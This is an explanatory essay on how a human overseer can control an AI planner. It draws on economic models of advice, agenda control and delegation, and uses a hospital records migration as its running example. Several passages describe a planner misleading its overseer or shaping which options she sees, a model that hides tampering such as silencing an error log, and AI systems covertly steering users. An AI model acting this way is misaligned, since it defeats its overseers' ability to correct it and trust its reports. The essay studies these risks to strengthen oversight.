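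Three quarters of the plans it recommends are good, so she gains 0.375 on average from each one she accepts. She therefore accepts them all, including those scored between 0.5 and 0.6, which she would have refused had she seen the scores. The planner would have accepted the same plans if she had delegated the decision to it, so it has all the real authority even though she keeps the formal authority. She loses little in this example, gaining about 0.19 per submitted plan instead of the 0.20 she would gain if she could see the scores. She would stop listening and refuse everything only if the planner's extra gain exceeded 5. Keeping the decision would then protect her, because delegating it would lose her money.

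Advice does as well as delegation here because the decision is yes-or-no, so more detailed reports would not improve it. The planner can distort the outcome only by getting a borderline plan approved, since it has no figure to inflate.

Garfagnini and colleagues find, however, that advice beats delegation if the director has information of her own, such as what the ward sisters told her about last year's failed upgrade. She refuses the plan if her information is very unfavourable, accepts it if her information is very favourable, and follows the planner's advice in between. Advice also beats a rule under which a plan goes ahead only if both of them vote for it. Under that rule, the planner's vote matters only when the director is also in favour, so the planner can be less careful. Human approval may therefore protect most when the human knows things the planner doesn't, and least when the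 planner treats it as a second safety check.

### What people do in experiments

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) compares advice with delegation in an experiment with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A manager and a worker played for money, and the manager had to choose project A, B or C. Only the worker saw which of four situations applied. In three of them, both did best with the same project. In the fourth, A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C did the reverse, and B gave each of them 80.

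The experimenters varied how likely the conflict was. Participants played 20 rounds in which the manager decided after receiving a message from the worker, and 20 in which the worker chose among the projects the manager allowed. Managers then chose between the two arrangements. In the table, informativeness measures how closely messages tracked the situation, and influence measures how closely managers' choices tracked the messages. Both range from 0 to 1.

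| Chance of conflict | Informativeness | Influence | Workers who were open about a conflict | Managers who kept the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 2% | 63% |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 7% | 65% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 12% | 71% |

Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and nearly always misled her when they did not. The theory predicts that messages will carry no information when the chance of conflict is 60%, but people communicated much more than it predicts. Even so, managers at that level would have earned more by ignoring the worker and choosing A every time. Advice earned managers significantly more than delegation only at 40%, and the difference was not significant at the other two levels.

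Delegation did not make workers generous either. When managers left all three projects open, workers in the conflict situation took C about 75 to 87% of the time, although it left the manager with 10 points. Managers responded sensibly by allowing fewer projects as conflict became more likely. In later rounds at the two higher levels of conflict, some managers had to either keep the decision or hand it over completely, and 85% and 94% kept it.

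Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suspect that a modest share of trusting managers explains much of the extra communication. If some managers take messages literally, even a selfish worker gains from telling the truth when interests match. This explanation is tentative, because their measures of individuals' honesty and trust predicted behaviour poorly. The comparison across the table is also imperfect, because the experimenters ran the 25% and 60% groups in separate waves with different sets of permitted messages.

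*Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016) describes an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim (2012) that compared two games. In the first, the worker's favourite action was always the manager's worst, but they agreed about all the others. The worker could therefore report honestly while the manager avoided that one action, and advice worked well. In the second, the worker always had an incentive to claim that their interests matched, so the manager did better to delegate. Most participants behaved as predicted, but a substantial fraction of managers in the second game still kept the decision.

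These experiments are better evidence about overseers than about AI planners. Workers are reluctant to lie because of upbringing and conscience, but a planner would have to acquire that reluctance in training, which may not have instilled it. The managers' behaviour is more likely to carry over to people overseeing AI. People hold on to decisions even when delegating is the better choice in theory, and they adjust their trust as conflict becomes more likely, though not always enough to benefit from the advice they get.

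### Checkable claims and rival planners

The cheap-talk limit applies to claims that the director cannot check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts it with *verifiable disclosure*, which the economists Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981. Under verifiable disclosure, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, and communication can work much better.

Suppose the planner has run a trial migration that proves how many days are needed, and it can either attach the results or leave them out. If it always left them out, the director would choose 50 days. But when 90 days are needed, the planner does better to attach the proof. Once the director expects this, she takes a missing proof as a sign that fewer days are needed, and she might choose 40. A planner whose proof shows 45 days did better to withhold it when she would have chosen 50, but now does better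 to attach it. The same reasoning applies to successively lower numbers until the director learns everything. Her loss falls from 0.031 to zero, even though the planner still has a bias of 10 days.

The director can learn this much from the planner's silence only by knowing that the trial took place and which way the planner leans. If the planner might not have run the trial, a missing result is ambiguous, and a planner that controls its own research could avoid tests whose results would work against it. The hospital can prevent this by requiring the trial before it considers any plan. The hospital also needs someone to confirm that the results are real, which takes time a busy director may not have.

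Even where checks are imperfect, a planner can face penalties for false statements, either in training or through occasional audits that lead the hospital to withdraw the planner's permissions. Kartik shows that penalties for lying can let more information through and can make advice more attractive relative to delegation.

A second planner with the opposite bias can also help. If one planner leans towards longer periods and the other towards shorter ones, each has reason to present the checkable evidence that the other leaves out. The director sees both sets of evidence, so she does not have to work out what a planner's silence means. The two planners' biases must differ, so two copies of one model would probably not work.

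Opposed planners give much weaker protection when they have only cheap talk. Suppose the right period is 40 days and both planners report that. The planner that leans towards longer periods could report 50 instead. To deter this, the director could threaten to choose 70 days whenever the reports disagree, leaving both planners worse off than if they had told the truth. But after hearing 50 and 40, she has no good reason to choose 70, so the threat would probably fail in a hospital even though it works in theory.

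### Knowledge that never appears in the plan

Even a planner with no bias can fail to pass on what it knows if the director can't follow its full report. Setting b to zero in the formula for the director's loss removes the second term and leaves 1/(12N²). This is the loss from her limited understanding, where N is now the number of equally wide categories she can tell apart. A director who can follow only "short" or "long" loses 1/48, even if the planner is completely honest. If she can tell five categories apart, she loses 0.0033, the same as an expert reader who takes advice from a planner with a bias of 1 day. Penalties for lying or a rival planner would not help her much, unless one of them produced an explanation she could follow.

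The planner may also represent something it never puts into words. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory, described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then searching for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The prediction model in some sense "knows" about the tampering, but the people who judge the plan see only the predicted pictures.

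In the hospital, the planner might search for the migration that leaves the fewest errors in the error report. It could do this by stopping the program that logs missing allergy records. To predict the clean report correctly, the model has to represent in some form that the logging has stopped. The director sees an accurate plan and an accurate forecast that the report will show zero errors.

The obvious remedy is to train a second component, a *reporter*, to answer questions about what the prediction model represents. The hospital could train it on past migrations for which staff know the answers. But two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the model represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person looking at the same evidence would conclude. Their answers agree wherever the staff understood what had happened, so the hospital cannot tell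 from correct answers in those cases which reporter it has. If the staff sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator even scores higher. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about honesty in general, that training that rewards believable answers does not favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is true.

*ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The planner may represent the migration through millions of numbers, none of which corresponds neatly to "the logging has stopped".

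The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator would give the same reassuring answer whenever the error report looked clean, while a direct translator's answers would change with the real state of the database. But a reporter could meet this standard without translating anything. It could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the visible evidence, then describe that situation. Its answers would vary just as much but contain nothing that the director could not have guessed. This counterexample shows that such a reporter could exist, but it doesn't show that training would usually produce one.

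*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes that language models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. It reviews evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find, without labelled examples, patterns in a model's internal activity that track truth. The paper proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, with the quality given as part of the input, and then asking it in deployment for what an ideal evaluator would want. The model would have to extrapolate from real evaluators to an ideal one, and researchers could not use the training examples to confirm that it had done so correctly.

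A more direct test is to hide knowledge in a model and try to get it out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three families of models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, replied as if the user were female but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. An AI auditor then used various techniques to try to guess the secret. In every setting, the most effective technique used only the text the model produced. Techniques that examined the model's internal activity also helped consistently, but less.

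This shows that an auditor can sometimes uncover what a model denies knowing, and that reading the model's internals is not always the best way to do it. But the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, so they could check every guess. If an auditor tells the hospital's director that a plan will stop the error logging, she can look for the step that does it. When the auditor finds nothing, though, she may not learn whether it missed something until after the wards have moved.

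## How much power lies in choosing which options the human sees?

Even if the planner passed on everything it knew and the overseer understood all of it, she could still end up far from the result she wanted, because she can choose only among the options the planner submits. The power to choose which options reach the decision-maker is called *agenda control*. Economists and political scientists have long studied it in votes on budgets and bills. In the simplest model, how strong it is depends mainly on what happens if the decision-maker refuses.

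### The setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local votes on public spending. A school board or agency, called the setter, proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. Residents cannot propose their own, so they compare the setter's figure with the fallback budget, usually fixed by law, that applies if the proposal fails. In the model, the setter wants as large a budget as possible and knows what the voters want, so it proposes the largest sum that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

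The hospital's director can face the same choice when the planner proposes how much to spend on the new record system. If she refuses the plan, the hospital patches the old system and spends £4 million less than she thinks right. The planner's ideal is £10 million more than she thinks right, perhaps because its training rewarded thorough migrations and ignored their cost. She dislikes overspending and underspending equally, so she accepts any plan that misses her ideal by less than £4 million. The planner therefore proposes overspending by just under £4 million, and she accepts. She is right to accept, but she ends up barely better off than if she had never had a planner.

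If the old system is in better shape and the fallback is −1, the same planner can get only about 1.

| Fallback | What the planner proposes | Director's distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 10 | 10 |
| −4 | Just under 4 | About 4 |
| −1 | Just under 1 | About 1 |
| 0 | Nothing she would accept | 0 |
| 3 | Nothing she would accept | 3 |

In the last row, the hospital already spends more than she would like, so she would refuse any increase, and the planner has no reason to propose a cut.

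Choosing the options gives a planner little power over a human with a good fallback, so improving the fallback may protect her more than studying the plan harder. Romer and Rosenthal applied this idea to "zero-base" budgeting, under which an agency's budget falls to nothing unless legislators renew it. Supporters hoped this would cut waste, but because nobody wants a valued programme to vanish, the threat of zero could help an agency win a larger budget. A hospital makes the same mistake if it lets its support contract lapse to force a decision. Paying for a six-month extension before the planner starts work would leave the director freer to refuse the plan.

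The model also assumes that the setter cannot change the fallback, but a planner that controls its own timetable can change it by submitting its plan just before the support contract ends.

Rosenthal (2012) later wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". One of its stronger assumptions is that the setter knows exactly what the voters will accept. Suppose the planner knows only that the fallback lies somewhere between −8 and 0, with every value equally likely. If it seeks only to minimize the outcome's average distance from its ideal, its best proposal is about 2.7, which the director accepts two times in three. The outcome is then about 2.2 from her ideal on average, compared with 4 if the planner always knew the fallback. She therefore gains from keeping her alternatives private, though that is difficult when the planner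 has read the hospital's contracts.

A planner that chooses the options has more power over a committee than over a single overseer, who can refuse any step that leaves her worse off than she already is. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another, each adapted to what the voters have just accepted. Suppose three department heads each care only about training days for their own staff and start with 4 days each. A planner trying to save training time proposes 5, 5 and 0, and the two who gain vote for it. It then proposes 6, 0 and 1, which again benefits two heads, and after that 0, 1 and 2. The three votes cut the total from 12 days to 3. These department heads don't look ahead, but Ali and colleagues prove that even voters who do will end up with the setter's favourite outcome, whatever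 the starting point, under a condition that holds when there are many ways to vary a proposal.

### Refusing, amending and asking for more options

In the example with a fallback of −4, the right to refuse gets the director a result of about 4. The right to amend gets her 0, because she can strike out the extra spending and approve the rest. The right to ask for more options may add nothing to the right to refuse. A planner that has to submit three plans can offer just under 4, 6 and 9, and she will pick the one she would have accepted anyway. If she sends that plan back, the planner can resubmit it, because she still prefers it to the fallback. Asking helps if she can say what the new option must look like, such as a plan that stays within the original budget, because she is then amending the plan in outline and leaving the details to the planner.

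Amendment looks best here because the director knows as much as the planner. When she knows less, a ban on amendments can benefit her. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, wanted to explain why the US House of Representatives often forbids itself to amend its committees' bills. In their model, a committee can spend resources to find out what a policy will do before it proposes a bill. The legislature may rewrite the bill under an open rule, but under a closed rule it must choose between the bill and the status quo.

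Under the open rule, the committee reports only vague ranges, as in cheap talk, because the legislature uses whatever it learns to undo the committee's bias. The committee then has less reason to gather information. The closed rule lets it keep some of the benefit of what it finds out.

Their formulas apply to the earlier question of how long to run both record systems. The right length lies between 0 and 100 days, and the planner aims 10 days too high. Suppose that refusing the plan means running both systems for 50 days. If 30 days are right, the planner proposes 40. The director can work out that it has added 10 days, but she may not remove them, and 40 is still better than 50. The planner also proposes exactly 10 days more than the right length whenever that length is under 40 days or over 80. If the right length is from 40 to 60 days, the 50-day fallback stands, and if it is from 60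 to 80, the planner proposes 90. The director's average loss is about 0.015, half the 0.031 she would lose if she could rewrite the plan (the open rule), but more than the 0.010 she would lose by letting the planner decide. The most the planner would give up to learn the right length also rises, from about 0.05 under the open rule to 0.09 under the closed rule, where she can only accept or refuse the plan.

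Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that the legislature gains from the ban unless its aims and the committee's are extremely far apart or the information takes too many resources to gather. In the spending example, the planner's bias is large and the director has nothing to learn from the planner, so the ban only hurts her. In the example about days, her uncertainty is ten times the planner's bias.

The argument about effort applies less well to AI. A committee may decide that hearings aren't worth the effort, but a hospital can instruct its planner to read the whole database and pay for the computing time. The argument about exactness does apply, as long as the director keeps to the ban even when she can infer from a proposal of 95 days that 85 would be enough.

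*Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks, 1999) models a legislature that chooses between the open and closed rules after seeing the bill. When policy has more than one dimension, the legislature almost always chooses the closed rule, and the outcome can be close to what the open rule would have produced.

### Announcing what is acceptable before the search

An overseer can also limit the planner's agenda control by stating what she will accept before it starts looking. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) ask how much she then loses compared with searching for herself. In their main model, the planner examines n candidate plans drawn independently from the same distribution, each worth x to the overseer and y to the planner. The planner submits one, and she never sees the rest. If she accepts anything, it submits the plan with the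 highest y, but if she announces a minimum value θ, it submits the plan with the highest y among those where x is at least θ.

They prove that a suitable minimum guarantees her, on average, at least half of what she would get by choosing the best of the n candidates herself, however badly the planner's interests conflict with hers. She sets θ at the median value of the best candidate, so that the best of the n has an even chance of exceeding it. (If many plans are worth exactly θ, the rule has to say whether those count.)

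The proof adds two parts of her expected value. The first is about ½θ, because there is roughly a one-half chance that some plan passes, and any plan that passes is worth at least θ to her. The second is the amount by which the submitted plan exceeds θ. For any given candidate, there is at least a one-half chance that none of the others passes. The planner then has to submit that candidate if it passes, and she gets its whole excess over θ. Summed over all the candidates, this comes to at least half of the expected excess of the best one. The two parts together are at least half of the best candidate's expected value.

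The same reasoning solves an older puzzle about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one immediately. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that if the prizes arrive in the order of the planner's preferences, a planner choosing its favourite acceptable plan is like a gambler taking the first acceptable prize. Results about the gambler's problem, known as prophet inequalities, therefore apply to delegation.

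Suppose the planner drafts ten migration plans whose values to the director are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its preferences are the exact opposite of hers. The best of the ten is worth 0.91 on average. With no minimum, the planner submits the worst, which is worth 0.09 on average. The median rule sets the minimum at 0.93, and she averages 0.48 because half the time no plan passes. With a minimum of 0.8, she averages 0.78. The median rule is safe for every distribution of values, but an overseer who knows roughly what the plans are worth can often do much better with a lower minimum.

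The guarantee rises to about 63% if values vary continuously and the planner's preferences are unrelated to hers rather than opposed. It approaches 74.5% for large n if she can also see how much the planner gains from its proposal and demands more of plans that benefit it greatly. For the basic rule, she needs to know how many candidates the planner examined, but not what it wants. A hospital can read that number from a log more easily than it can discover an AI system's aims.

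Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove that no more elaborate arrangement with the same planner, such as asking for a menu or a report on everything it found, can do better than the best rule for accepting a single proposal. This is the general reason extra options from one planner add so little.

These results assume that the director can tell what a plan is worth to her once she sees it. If she sometimes overrates plans, a planner that examines 10,000 drafts is more likely to find one that passes only because she misjudged it than a planner that examines ten. The model also assumes that the fallback is worth zero and that every plan is worth at least that much. Finally, it requires the director to refuse a plan worth 0.75 when the minimum is 0.8, even though accepting it would be better than having no plan.

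A principal can set rules other than a minimum value. In Armstrong and Vickers's *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), the principal specifies which projects the agent may choose. She can verify what the chosen project is like but doesn't know which others were available. Ruling out a mediocre project may lead the agent to choose a better one, or may leave her with no project at all.

*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, an economist's post inspired by their work, gives numbers that fit the hospital. Moving every ward in one weekend is always possible, and is worth 9 to the planner and 10 to the director. Moving ward by ward is worth 7 to the planner and 100 to the director, but has a 70% chance of being feasible. If she permits both, the planner always proposes the weekend move and she gets 10. If she forbids the weekend move, she gets 70 on average, with a 30%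 risk of having no plan. If she instead accepts a weekend plan at random 77% of the time, the planner prefers to propose the ward-by-ward move whenever it is feasible, and she gets about 72 on average. But to forbid the weekend move, she has to know that a better plan might exist.

### Recommendations that a planner will not change

The planner's training also limits the agenda, and the hospital has no control over that training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the title phrase for the range of recommendations that an AI system can realistically produce, given how its vendor trained it. A customer can change the prompt, but that only shifts the recommendations within that range.

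Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the values vendors train models for, such as safety or honesty, and one that served the company's interests. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' demands, a financial crisis and competition. A model reversed if it favoured the cautious option in neutral terms but chose the other more than half the time under pressure.

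| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| The same model after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Because the two Llama models differ only in their later training, that training caused the change. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty, but GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases involving harm to third parties and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%.

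Park measures how far a model has to move using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If a model picks an option with probability p in neutral terms, bringing it down to an even split takes a shift of at least

½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

This is 0.51 for p = 0.9 and 2.76 for p = 0.999, so a strong initial preference is much harder to overcome than a moderate one.

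Training also changed whose interests Llama put first. Asked to rank five groups in eight business decisions before training, Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%, but its rankings were about as lopsided as before.

Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes further than the experiment supports. The prompts were deliberately simple, nobody argued with the models, and all four models were small. They chose between two options that Park had supplied, so the study measured which option they endorsed, not which ones they would have left off a list. A hospital may also be glad that its planner keeps recommending the safer course in a financial crisis. But if the planner always puts the slowest migration first, the director may mistake this for a judgement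 about her hospital.

### What AI-chosen options do to people's choices

The best experimental evidence on steering comes from shopping. The Commonplace (2026), a research newsletter, summarises two experiments by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro with 2,012 participants. Conversational AI agents steered people towards sponsored products at nearly three times the rate of traditional search. The experimenters assigned sponsorships at random, so better products cannot explain the difference. Few participants noticed, and a "Sponsored" label had no meaningful effect.

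An article in ProMarket describes how a chat interface changes which products shoppers see and how those products are described. Ordinary shopping search tends to show products that sell well, while conversational systems favour established brands, which often cost more. People who used the AI spent more than people who used search, even though they trusted the tool less and found the task harder. Distrust alone doesn't seem to protect people, perhaps because they still choose from the options they are shown.

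Suggestions can change opinions as well as purchases. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes experiments in which people wrote about political topics with an assistant whose suggestions leaned one way. Their attitudes moved in that direction, while a control group's did not. Most of the people who used the assistant called it balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

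A hospital director reviewing a migration plan has more expertise and more at stake than someone buying headphones, so these effects may not be the same size for her, though she still cannot correct for steering she does not notice. Some experimenters set up the AI to steer people's choices, so their results show what such systems can do, but not how often they do it unprompted.

Having a second AI system check the menu may not solve this. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested leading language models on a task designed for people, varying the default option, the suggestions and the highlighted information. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) cites earlier work in which such nudges affected AI agents significantly more than they affected humans. An AI checker may therefore need to see the facts about each option without the planner's ordering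 and emphasis.

### Rival planners, "do nothing" and rejected drafts

Planners do not automatically compete, so hiring a second one, an obvious remedy, may not help. Drexler's open agency model relies on having several. Suppose the fallback is −4 and a second planner has an ideal of 6. If both planners care only about how much the hospital spends, neither gains by undercutting the other, and the director still ends up with just under 4. They will undercut each other if each gains from having its own plan chosen, or if one leans towards spending too little. A planner with an ideal of −10 would answer a proposal of 3.9 with −3.8, the first would reply with 3.7, and their proposals would move towards 0.

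Rival planners also weaken the case for banning amendments. According to *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, when committees have different preferences, an open rule, which allows amendments, can in theory produce a fully efficient result, while a closed rule, which bans them, never does. When the committees' preferences are alike, no rule is fully efficient, and the closed rule makes better use of their information. A director with two opposed planners should therefore keep the right to rewrite their proposals. Buying the planners from different vendors may not make them opposed, since GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answers to all 20 of Park's dilemmas when these were worded neutrally.

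Requiring a "do nothing" option reminds the director that she can refuse, and makes the planner state what would happen if she did. The planner should not be her only source for that estimate. If it convinces her that the fallback is −6 when it is really −4, she will accept a plan at 5.9 and end up worse off than if she had refused. Lupia (1992) models voters who know the status quo better than a new proposal, and a director who has run the old system for years is usually in that position. She loses this advantage when the support contract is about to end, because "do nothing" then means something the hospital has never tried. Her own staff should estimate the consequences of refusing before they see the plan.

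A list of rejected alternatives would help with tools such as Claude Code's plan mode, where the user may see only the recommended approach. But if the planner writes the list, it can choose alternatives that make its recommendation look good. A log that the software keeps automatically is harder to slant and also records how many drafts the planner examined. In the example with ten drafts, a director who could read and judge them all would get 0.91 instead of 0.78. With thousands of drafts, staff could check a random sample for any that she would have preferred.

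Options the planner never generated don't appear in any log. The director can partly make up for this by writing down what a good plan must achieve, and one rough plan of her own, before she sees any draft. If the planner then has to estimate the cost of her plan alongside its own, she will have at least one option that did not come from the planner.

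## What can an overseer with little time control?

The director could strengthen her position by estimating the fallback, sampling rejected drafts and sketching a plan of her own, but these take hours she may not have. A shortage of time weakens her control over the decision. Its effect on her results depends on how the planner responds to being checked, and in the best-known economic model of the problem, her results can improve.

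### Aghion and Tirole's model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses a superior, here the overseer, who has the right to decide but must work to learn the facts. Several possible projects look identical at first, and some would be disastrous. The overseer learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the planner does so with probability e. Each chooses how hard to work at finding out.

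If the overseer learns the facts, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth B. If only the planner learns them, it proposes its own favourite and she *rubber-stamps* it, which means approving it without an independent judgement. This is the sensible thing to do, because picking a project blindly risks disaster and the planner's favourite is worth something to her on average. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

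EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her attention.

The first term is what she gains from projects she chooses herself. The second is what she gains from plans she approves without examining them, where α is the fraction of B that the planner's favourite gives her on average. The third is what she gives up by studying the projects instead of doing other work.

Suppose B = 1 and α = 0.6, and the planner gains 0.8 when its favourite project goes ahead. The planner loses e²/2 from effort e, and the overseer loses kE²/2 from attention E, so a higher k means her time is scarcer. She studies the projects until further attention would lose her as much as it gains her, which gives kE = 1 − 0.6e. The planner chooses its effort the same way, which gives e = 0.8(1 − E). The last column of the table shows her payoff if the planner's effort never changes.

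| Cost of attention (k) | E | e | Overseer's payoff | Her payoff if e is always 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Too high for any review | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

When k rises from 2 to 5, the overseer learns the facts much less often, yet her payoff goes up. The projects she chooses herself contribute 0.08 to her payoff after deducting the attention she spends, down from 0.23. But the plans she approves without knowing the facts contribute 0.38, up from 0.21. If she usually picks her own project, most of the planner's effort is wasted, so the planner has more reason to find out which project works when she seldom overrules it.

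Aghion and Tirole say only that an overseer could do better or worse when she has less time, and the table shows both. An overseer with plenty of time (k = 1) learns everything herself and gets 0.50, although the planner contributes nothing. She does worst at about k = 1.6, where she checks enough to reduce the planner's effort but too little to make up for it.

The hospital's director would normally start reading only after the planner had finished. Aghion and Tirole also cover this case, and with the same numbers her payoff still rises, from 0.41 to 0.45.

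She cannot get the same benefit by deciding to look less. Once she has a plan, she gains by checking it, and the planner can foresee that. A promise not to overrule would help only if the planner believed it. Having too much other work is more convincing than a promise. If one director with k = 2 supervises five planners on separate projects, and the burden of supervising depends on the total attention she gives them, she learns the facts about each project only 5% of the time. Her payoff per project is 0.47, compared with 0.43 when she supervises one. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed firm always gives its managers somewhat more subordinates than they can supervise comfortably.

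The planner works even harder if the director hands over the decision altogether, and this can leave her better off. Suppose the director's favourite project would give the planner 60% of what the planner's own favourite would. At k = 2, she then gets 0.46 by letting the planner decide, compared with 0.43 if she keeps the decision. In the cheap-talk model, delegation helped for a different reason, which was that the planner's reports were vague.

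### Does an AI planner work harder when nobody overrules it?

Aghion and Tirole's argument, like Gilligan and Krehbiel's about committees, depends on effort responding to incentives. If an AI planner's training, instructions and computing time don't change with the director's habits, e is fixed and the last column of the table applies. Making attention easier for her (a lower k) then always helps her. With e = 0.7, she gets 0.50 at k = 2 and 0.45 at k = 5.

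If effort is fixed, the overseer also has no reason to delegate in this model. For any given E and e, letting the planner decide lowers the overseer's payoff by Ee(1 − α)B, her loss in the cases where both sides know the facts and she would have chosen differently. She gains nothing in return, because the planner works no harder. At k = 2 and e = 0.7, she gets 0.50 by keeping the decision and 0.44 by giving it up.

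Review could still affect how much effort an AI planner makes. If reviewers discarded its research in many of its training tasks, it may have learned to do less research whenever a reviewer seems likely to step in. The people who configure the planner may also make less effort. A hospital analyst has less reason to spend a week connecting it to the pharmacy's database if the director ignores the results.

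*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies Aghion and Tirole's model to AI systems that act strategically, and calls the exercise speculative. In earlier models of human control, an AI predicted interventions from people's past behavior. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the AI's beliefs about what the human knows also matter, because an uninformed overseer has no basis for overruling it. A strategic planner would therefore have reason to watch what the director reads. The paper raises the possibility of giving people information about an AI's performance that the AI would ignore. A planner that ignored the director's knowledge would have no reason to work less when she was well informed.

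Review can also make a subordinate try harder. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with a monitoring model, in which both sides already know what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or a false tax return. More checking then improves behaviour. If the hospital tells its planner to test every backup and the planner might skip some, the director's spot checks are this kind of monitoring.

*Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) describes another way this can happen. Steve Jobs intervened constantly in his designers' work at Apple, once asking for 50 versions of a cardboard box, and the designers often said his interventions motivated them. In the paper's model, the agent finds an idea and the principal then investigates what it is worth to each of them. If their interests are close, the principal mostly rejects ideas that would have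 hurt both, so the agent can expect more from the ideas that survive and has more reason to look for them. If their interests conflict, she often rejects ideas the agent would have liked, and the agent's effort falls, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

An experiment could show which of these cases describes an AI planner. Researchers would give copies of one planner the same hospital migrations and tell each copy, truthfully, that an overseer would overrule it never, a third of the time or nearly always. They would record how many files each copy read and how many tests it ran. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which copy had written each one. If grades fell as overruling became more common, that would point to Aghion and Tirole's effect. Flat grades would point to fixed effort, and rising grades to monitoring or collaboration. Because habits come from training, the researchers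 should also train copies under different rates of overruling.

Scarce attention is an advantage only if the fall in effort is large enough. In the example, raising E by 0.1 lowers e by 0.08. If it lowered e by only 0.04, the director would again do better at k = 2 than at k = 5, with 0.50 instead of 0.48. The two results are equal when the fall is about 0.055. Until someone measures an effect that large in AI planners, a hospital has no good reason to keep its director busy to increase the planner's effort.

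Another assumption of the model is that the planner's preferred plan is never worse for the overseer than doing nothing. If it could be worse, she should not approve it without checking, however busy she is. Aghion and Tirole note that if the facts are checkable, an uninformed superior can still use her formal authority by refusing to approve anything until the agent has shown that the disastrous project is ruled out. For example, the director could refuse to open any migration plan that comes without a successful test of restoring the old database. Checking for this takes a few minutes and doesn't require her to understand the rest of the plan.

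Deadlines also reduce checking. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior investigates less when a project will soon lose its value, and approves it without looking if she trusts the agent enough. They add, without a formal analysis, that an agent might delay a proposal to avoid being overruled, and that only an agent who prefers a different project from hers would want to. A late proposal is therefore a warning that the agent's preferences may differ from hers. A director who receives a plan days before the support contract ends has unusually good reason to read it carefully, even though she has little time to do so.

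### When plans arrive faster than anyone can read them

The director's problem gets worse when several planners work for her. Suppose they submit 20 plans a week, each takes an hour to review, and she has 10 hours. Ten plans are left over every week, so after 12 weeks 120 are waiting, and a new one would wait 12 weeks for its turn. If she spends 15 hours a week reviewing, the backlog still grows by five plans a week. With only 10 hours, she can keep up only by spending half an hour on each plan, leaving half of them unread, finding a second reader or slowing the planners down.

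*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an organisation measure the review load on each person and set a limit. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation should introduce delays, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Each of these measures loses some of the speed that made AI planners attractive.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that faced this choice. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

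| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated AI reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

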